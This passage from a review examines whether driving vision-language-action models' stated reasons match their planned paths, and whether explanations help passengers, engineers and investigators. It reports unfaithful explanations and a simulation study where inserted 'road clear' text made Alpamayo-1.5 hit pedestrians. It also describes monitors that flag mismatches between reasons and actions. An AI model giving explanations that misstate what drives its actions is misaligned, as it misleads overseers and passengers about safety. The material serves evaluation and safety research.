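On this evidence, a coin toss would predict the Alpamayo models' direction as well as their own text does. But whether a path ends to the left or right also depends on how the road curves. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 m to the right of its starting direction because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, however, the car moved left, from 0.96 m right of the center to 0.54 m left of it.

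Even a very slight curve can cause this. After *L* metres, a road with radius *R* has moved about *L*²/(2*R*) sideways. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 128 m at 20 m/s, so a curve with a radius of 4 km, which most drivers would call straight, would cancel out a 2 m nudge. AutoVLA's paths are much less affected if its stated moves are mostly turns at junctions, as the 7 m gap suggests. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could account for both its text and its path.

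Curves can't easily explain the whole result, though. If roads bend left about as often as right, "left" paths should still end farther left on average, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the median difference is 1 cm. With about 80 scenes on each side, chance could hide a small nudge. Measuring the same paths from the center of the lane would be much clearer.

### Removing the object from the picture

To test whether a model's stated reason depends on the scene, Manalu and colleagues removed the object the text named. They used an image editor that also erases shadows and reflections, discarded edits that left traces, and kept 104 to 164 objects for each of three models. Each model then wrote new text and planned a new path.

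When an object was removed from a scene, the models' new text never treated it as still there. This is encouraging because it shows that the models were not just repeating stock phrases about trucks and pedestrians. Their paths changed less consistently. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

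A truck can be visible, and the text can name it correctly, without the truck having any effect on the car. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, built a test around this distinction. They sort everything in a scene into three groups:

- An **active** object changes the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Without it over the last 2 seconds, the car would now be moving differently.
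- A **dormant** object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the curb.
- A **distractor** is visible but irrelevant, like a car parked well away from the lane.

A language model drafted the classifications for real scenes from Boston and Singapore, and people reviewed every one, making corrections in 46% of the scenes. The researchers made 7,285 questions from these, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Guessing would get 45.8% of the questions right.

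Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model, scored highest, at 70.6%. The best driving VLA scored 69.3%. Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA built on a Cosmos-Reason model, scored only 36.9%. A score that far below chance probably reflects formatting problems, since unreadable answers counted as wrong. On average, the ten driving VLAs scored 6.8 points higher on active objects than on distractors, while the three general models scored 6.5 points lower. Chembu and colleagues infer that driving models too readily treat a conspicuous object as a cause. A passenger reading such a model's reasons could get a correct description of something that had nothing to do with the maneuver.

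Chembu and colleagues also found that, in unaltered scenes, a model's score on these questions was almost unrelated to how accurately it predicted the driver's real path (a correlation of −0.1). They also described a change to the scene in words, such as a red light, and compared each model's new path with a reference path. For two types of question, their published averages give correlations of about 0.3 and 0.7 between correct answers and path error, so models that answered better tended to have *worse* paths. Thirteen models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The cameras also still showed the original scene, and a car that keeps driving through a green light when a sentence calls it red may be doing the right thing.

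### Does the text affect Alpamayo-1.5 or not?

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasons directly. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they inserted five incompatible reasons, including ones for an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5 produced almost the same path each time. This seems to contradict the effects that Manalu and colleagues measured.

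A third team, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), had already done a similar experiment in *VLADriveBench*. They drove Alpamayo-1.5 along an empty simulated street and inserted text about a pedestrian or a stopped car. As a check, they also fed the model's own text back in, which changed nothing.

| Study | Scenes | Effect of changed text on Alpamayo-1.5's path |
|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | One | None visible when plotted |
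| Manalu and colleagues | 349 | 0.5 to 0.6 m on average, beyond a paraphrase |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One empty street, 7 runs of 38 steps | 0.35 to 0.39 m less distance covered in the first 2 s |

The results can be reconciled. A shift of half a metre is hard to see in a plot of a path that may be 50 m long, and an average of half a metre can include many scenes with no shift. One scene judged by eye therefore can't rule out the effect that the other studies measured, and Chembu and colleagues limit their claim to that scene. Their paths also stayed together when they hid both the images and the car's past motion, which is when the text should have mattered most. The same thing would happen if the inserted text never reached the path generator.

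The text's effect also depends on what the cameras show. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, in scenes where the car normally stopped every time. The car then hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, which is the case closest to the running example of a van directly ahead.

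Small effects also add up when wrong text is inserted at every step. On the empty street, text about a stopped car shortened the first 2 seconds of each planned path by 0.39 m, but after 5.9 seconds of driving with that text, the car was 20.1 m behind. Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures upper limits because the Alpamayo models, which NVIDIA trained on real roads, probably rely more on text when given unfamiliar simulator images.

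### Training a model to match its reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The path often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a different model whose text has three parts, a description of the scene, a justification and a named maneuver, followed by the path. Five checks cover the chain:

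1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the maneuver follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the maneuver?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled many examples as consistent or inconsistent, and agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers used these labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which gives each check a probability *c* of being consistent. The driving model's reward combines the accuracy of the path with these probabilities:

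$$\text{reward} = -\,D(a,\, a_{\text{expert}}) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log c_k$$

They trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 German scenes.

| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasons like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
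| Reward for accuracy and consistency (Pinocchio) | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The consistency reward made the paths about 4% less accurate than the accuracy reward alone did, a small loss. But Gemini supplied both the labels for Pinocchio and the scores in the table, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what Gemini scores highly.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model both identified the hazard in its text and planned an appropriate path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about two scenes, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

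Other evidence suggests that training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasons and its actions. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1. They attribute this to Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between reasons and actions, but they note that the model also had a stronger language model and more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

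### Checking the reason during the drive

Yu and colleagues propose using the text as a specification and raising an alarm when the path departs from it. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulations reconstructed from real drives, choosing them to cover varied situations.

The researchers checked the stated reasons themselves before comparing them with the car's path. A third were unreliable because they were unsupported by the scene, unsafe or incoherent. Most of these misdescribed the scene, for example by citing a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. A stated reason for a swerve is therefore more likely to be wrong than one for ordinary driving.

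Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 paths didn't do what the text said. Yu and colleagues tried three automatic monitors on these pairs, and scored them by F1, which is 1 for a monitor with no misses or false alarms:

- One converts both text and path into labels from a fixed list and compares them (F1 of 0.38).
- Another gives a language model the text and the path's coordinates (0.56 to 0.62, depending on the language model).
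- The best also supplies the path's position relative to the lane, which solves the problem of the trash bin on the curve (0.65 to 0.82).

With Claude Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. Speed is an obstacle because Alpamayo-1.5 plans every 0.1 seconds, while a monitor using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per check. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, was the only language-based judge that could nearly keep up, but it had the lowest score of the lane-aware monitors.

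Mismatches are worth detecting for safety because 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. But people had already removed the unreliable reasons by hand, and a car on the road would have to filter them out itself. Otherwise the monitor would approve a path that correctly followed a mistaken plan.

### Why agreement is not enough

If a model's text says "nudge left" and the car nudges left, the text may have steered the path, or the images may have produced both separately. Foutter and colleagues prove that if their consistency checks are perfect, a model whose path depends on the scene only through its text must pass them. Passing every check doesn't prove that the path depends on the text, because a model can also pass while computing its path without using the text.

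ORION is a real example of a model whose text influences its planned path, but not through the text's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that its text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, which was more consistent than the Alpamayo models. They then took text that made ORION plan a shorter path and shuffled the words into nonsense. The effect barely changed (0.43 m instead of 0.44 m). Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

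Disagreement between a model's text and its driving can also mislead. When Alpamayo-1.5 was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane, its text and speed agreed only 13% of the time. Much of this kind of mismatch came from text that still called for slowing down after the car had almost stopped. Yet the tests with inserted text showed that the meaning of the model's sentences does affect its path. As with saliency maps, only an intervention can show whether a plausible explanation affects what the model does.

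If editing a driving model's explanation changes its path, the stated decision may have caused the change, while the words after "because" had no effect. All the changes of meaning that Manalu and colleagues tested altered the decision, such as "nudge left", and some altered the reason too. Testing the reason requires changing the scene, for example by removing a van cited as the reason and checking whether both the text and the path change.

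The sentence also doesn't explain why the car didn't brake, since the van was a reason either to brake or to swerve. To find out, an engineer could edit the images to lengthen the gap or block the free lane, then check whether the model both writes that it will brake and plans a path in which the car brakes.

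## Do these explanations help people?

A faithful explanation is still useless to someone who can't use it to predict what the controller will do or to find its faults. Researchers therefore test explanations on people as well as on controllers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that these tests should measure what people can do with an explanation. That depends on the person, since an explanation that helps a researcher debug a controller may not help a passenger judge when to trust it.

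| What the explanation should help people do | How to test it | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Show a scene and an explanation, then ask what the controller will do | People can often guess, and one action says little about a long plan |
| Find the controller's goal | Train controllers on different rewards and ask which reward this one pursues | Someone has to train the extra controllers |
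| Spot a fault | Give a controller a known defect and ask people to find or repair it | Deliberate defects may be unlike real ones |
| Choose the better controller | Show two controllers and ask which one should drive | The two may differ only in rare situations |
| Trust it to the right degree | Compare how much people rely on the controller with how well it performs | The test needs bad controllers as well as good ones |

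An explanation used in a prediction test must not contain the answer. If it names the next action, people can predict that action without understanding why the controller chose it. Similarly, people who are given a counterfactual input already know what would have made the car brake.

### Why liking an explanation is a poor measure

It is much easier to ask people whether they liked an explanation than to test whether they understood it. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, asked participants whether its explanations were satisfying, sufficient and helpful for understanding. Such answers show what people think of an explanation, but people may be wrong about how much they have understood.

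Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both opinions and understanding. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game, with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four methods:

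- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps;
- a sentence stating the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA.

Guessing would get 25% of answers right. The ratings in the last three columns run from 1 to 5. "When confident" covers answers people marked as confident or very confident.

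| Method | Correct | Correct when confident | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 57% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People said they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but their answers based on those sentences were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The expected rewards got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. With the saliency maps, people were confident in nearly half their answers, and about three quarters of those confident answers were wrong. For each of the four goals, the most common answer based on a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network relied on different parts of the screen for a given goal than people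 expected.

Even the better results need some caution. The expected rewards worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could answer by looking at the sign. The videos may have worked because people could watch the agent pursue its goal. The study had no group that watched ordinary play, so it can't show how much choosing a similar situation helped. The task also puts saliency maps at a disadvantage, because they explain single actions rather than goals.

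Huber and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their generated counterfactual images helped people understand which strategies the agents were following, but people were not satisfied with the images.

### Watching both futures

Amitai and colleagues ran a similar test of COViz videos, which show what would follow from the chosen action and from the second-best one. They trained three highway-driving agents that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping right. Participants saw four scenes for each agent and judged which of two rewards the agent weighted more heavily. In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation. In the second, each saw all three types that explained individual decisions.

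| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent driving, no further explanation | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Bars showing the Q-value for each reward | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly better than either explanation alone. In the second study people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result.

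Yet 53% of participants in the second study ranked the combination last, and one called it "too confusing for me". COViz was ranked first by 57%. In the first study, the people who got no further explanation had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. A company that chose its display based on customers' preferences could easily pick one from which they learn less.

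Septon and colleagues reported a similar result from studies of 90 and 50 people, which also found no significant difference in satisfaction or confidence. The two papers share their authors, and their designs and group sizes are so similar that they may describe some of the same experiments. The papers should probably not count as independent confirmation.

The choice of scenes also matters. Amitai and colleagues repeated the test with scenes typical of each agent's driving instead of ones where the two actions led to very different outcomes. In these less informative scenes, people did worse than chance with either explanation alone. A swerve to avoid a collision would be an informative scene, but people in the test had to say what an agent values in general, not why it chose one maneuver over another.

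### Are contrastive explanations easier to use?

The philosophical case for contrastive explanations is that they leave out whatever the fact and foil have in common. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether this makes them easier to use. Participants used a decision tree describing an agent's policy to predict its next move in a 20-by-20 maze.

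A *complete* explanation was a tree that gave the agent's action in every position. A *contrastive* one gave the action only where the agent differed from Alice, a player whose rule participants had first memorized, and gave "same as Alice" everywhere else. Alice's rule was to go up from the lower half of the maze, go down from the upper half, and stay put if the way was blocked.

The small trees had four or five endpoints and the large ones nine or ten. Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions, leaving 51.

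| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster to use | Which felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences. Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even at half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree.

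This result probably doesn't carry over to large policies. The researchers kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen, and they expect much larger complete explanations to be so hard to follow that contrastive ones could become more helpful. A complete explanation of a network that drives from camera images would have to cover every scene the car might encounter, which would make it too long for anyone to read.

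The study also compared two whole policies and asked *what* the agent would do, while a passenger who asks why the car didn't brake wants a reason for one choice. The passenger already has the alternative, braking, in mind and doesn't have to memorize it. A contrast did help in another study that Narayanan and colleagues cite. People chose the better of two controllers more reliably after seeing where the two disagreed than after seeing a separate summary of each.

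### People prefer purposes

When people explain driving themselves, they often say what the driver was trying to achieve. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected such explanations in a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). They compared three *explanatory modes*, which for a car stopping at a crossing might be:

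- **Teleological**, which gives a purpose: "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross."
- **Mechanistic**, which gives an earlier cause: "It stopped because there were pedestrians at the crossing."
- **Counterfactual**, which gives a change that would have led to something else: "If there had been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped."

In the first study, 54 people each watched seven short animations from a set of 14. They responded to three prompts that asked for explanations, one for each mode, and a fourth that asked only for a description. In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations from the first three prompts.

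Raters gave slightly but reliably higher scores to explanations from the teleological and mechanistic prompts than to those from the counterfactual prompt. For all three prompts, the best predictor of both perceived quality and trust was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to". The ratings did not depend on whether the writers had believed that a person or a computer was driving.

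The low scores for counterfactuals apply only to counterfactual inputs, meaning changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, because the prompt asked for those. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual outcome can express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". The teleological prompt also invited a contrast, since it asked why the car took these actions "over different actions". The results therefore don't count against telling a passenger that the car swerved because braking would have ended in a collision.

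However, the ratings measure only plausibility. The writers were explaining animations, so there were no controller calculations to check their explanations against. Gyevnar and colleagues also leave open whether teleological explanations help people predict what a car will do.

### When the controller has no purpose to report

The preference for explanations that cite a purpose is hard to satisfy for networks that learn by imitation, because they may copy human swerves without calculating any consequences. Researchers can still test whether a purpose describes what such a network does. Gyevnar and colleagues note that goals are useful explanations because they still apply when circumstances change. For example, someone who wants to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed. If the car swerves left to avoid collisions, it should swerve right when only the right lane is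 free, and brake hard when both lanes are blocked. A network that has merely learned to steer left around vans may fail both tests.

If the network passes the test, "to avoid a collision" is a reasonable summary of its behavior, though it doesn't show how the network chose this particular swerve. If the network fails, the car could still display a message that braking would have led to a collision, provided a simulation supports this. That would justify the swerve without claiming that the network had calculated the outcome of braking.

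Explaining an action by its purpose, as in "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian," also risks encouraging people to think of the car as a person. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that, after a crash, a company could use such wording to draw attention away from the car's designers.

### Passengers and safety drivers

For passengers, the timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself. They trusted the car more when it explained an action 7 seconds beforehand than when it explained just afterwards or not at all. Explaining afterwards was no better for trust than giving no explanation, and neither timing significantly changed anxiety or mental workload.

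A warning 7 seconds ahead works for a planned lane change but not for the swerve in the running example. At 20 m/s, the car covers 140 m in that time, but the obstacle was 22 m away.

A full explanation can also take too much attention. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes an experiment in which a car took over from the driver and braked suddenly for an obstacle. Drivers who were told beforehand both how the car was acting and why drove most safely, but they also had the highest mental workload. Du and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same experiment, add that drivers who were told only how the car was acting drove least safely. A safety driver who has a second or two to decide whether to take over may therefore need a very short message that still includes the reason.

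Passengers have more time, though they may not want constant commentary. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people simulated rides in virtual reality. One version of the car announced every event immediately, while the other sometimes waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Speaks selectively |
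|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Waiting to give an explanation did not significantly reduce usefulness, but giving none did. Usefulness dropped most when the car stopped for a pedestrian without saying anything, even though passengers were watching the road. One participant said that a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". This is only true if the message comes from the part of the car that made the choice. In the CW-Net road tests, the safety driver assumed that the planner was accounting for a cyclist when it wasn't, and a "stopping for cyclist" message would have reinforced that mistake.

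For a swerve, it seems sensible for the car to delay its explanation until it is safely in the next lane, when the passenger can listen and the system has had time to check the explanation.

### Trusting the car to the right degree

More trust is only an improvement if the car deserves it, and explanations can change trust even when the car drives the same way. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) kept the driving constant and varied how many errors the car's explanations contained. Average confidence in the car's driving ability was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with a low level of error and 2.84 with a high level.

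People were evidently using the explanations to judge the driving. That is reasonable if an incorrect explanation shows that the car misinterpreted the road, but not if a separate text generator made the mistake. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a fluent generator could make a car that drives badly seem competent. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the difficulty and potential harm of a situation affected confidence more when explanations contained some errors than when they were accurate.

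None of these three driving studies compared good controllers with bad ones, so they can't show whether explanations help people tell the difference. A proper test would score an explanation higher if it lowered people's trust when the car was about to make a mistake.

### Engineers and crash investigators

An engineer can spend hours on one swerve, rerunning the controller and investigating whatever looks odd. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test suited to this kind of work. Researchers would deliberately break a controller, give an AI coding agent an explanation method and ask it to repair the controller. They would score the method by how well the repaired controller performs.

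The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The second is similar to the fault in the car that ignores a collision because it is too far in the future. A saliency map probably wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, but a chart of expected rewards over time might.

The coding agent could use the method repeatedly, changing its questions as it learned more. People want this too. Rachum and colleagues cite interviews in which 25 of 26 medical and policy experts said a main frustration was that they couldn't explore an explanation through conversation.

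The proposal has no results yet, and earlier results are a reason not to expect too much. Rachum and colleagues describe one benchmark for language models in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation, and another in which tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator. They therefore plan to include a coding agent that has no explanation method but can still read the code and run experiments. Results with a coding agent may also not apply to human engineers.

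For a crash investigator, faithfulness matters more than brevity or ease of reading. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) suggests that cars could store a continuous record of actions and explanations for forensic use. This record would be much more useful if it also contained the sensor readings, the rejected candidate trajectories and the software version. An investigator could then rerun the decision and check the stored explanation, which might otherwise be plausible but impossible to test.

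### From games to roads

Most of the studies with objective scores used small, simplified environments. The maze and highway agents each had five possible actions, and participants could see everything that mattered. The HEADD animations showed traffic from above, without the sensor errors that real controllers face. Performance in these settings is weak evidence of whether people can follow an explanation that involves a long maneuver, a misread distance or an object that has disappeared from view. In their earlier paper on recurring behaviors, Rachum and colleagues also call it an open question whether explaining such behaviors improves decisions in safety-critical domains.

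The CW-Net online study came closer by using real driving situations, but it tested only prediction. To test whether people understand a swerve, researchers could show them similar-looking swerves, some caused by a real van and others by a shadow that the controller mistook for a van. A useful explanation would help people identify the cause of each swerve.
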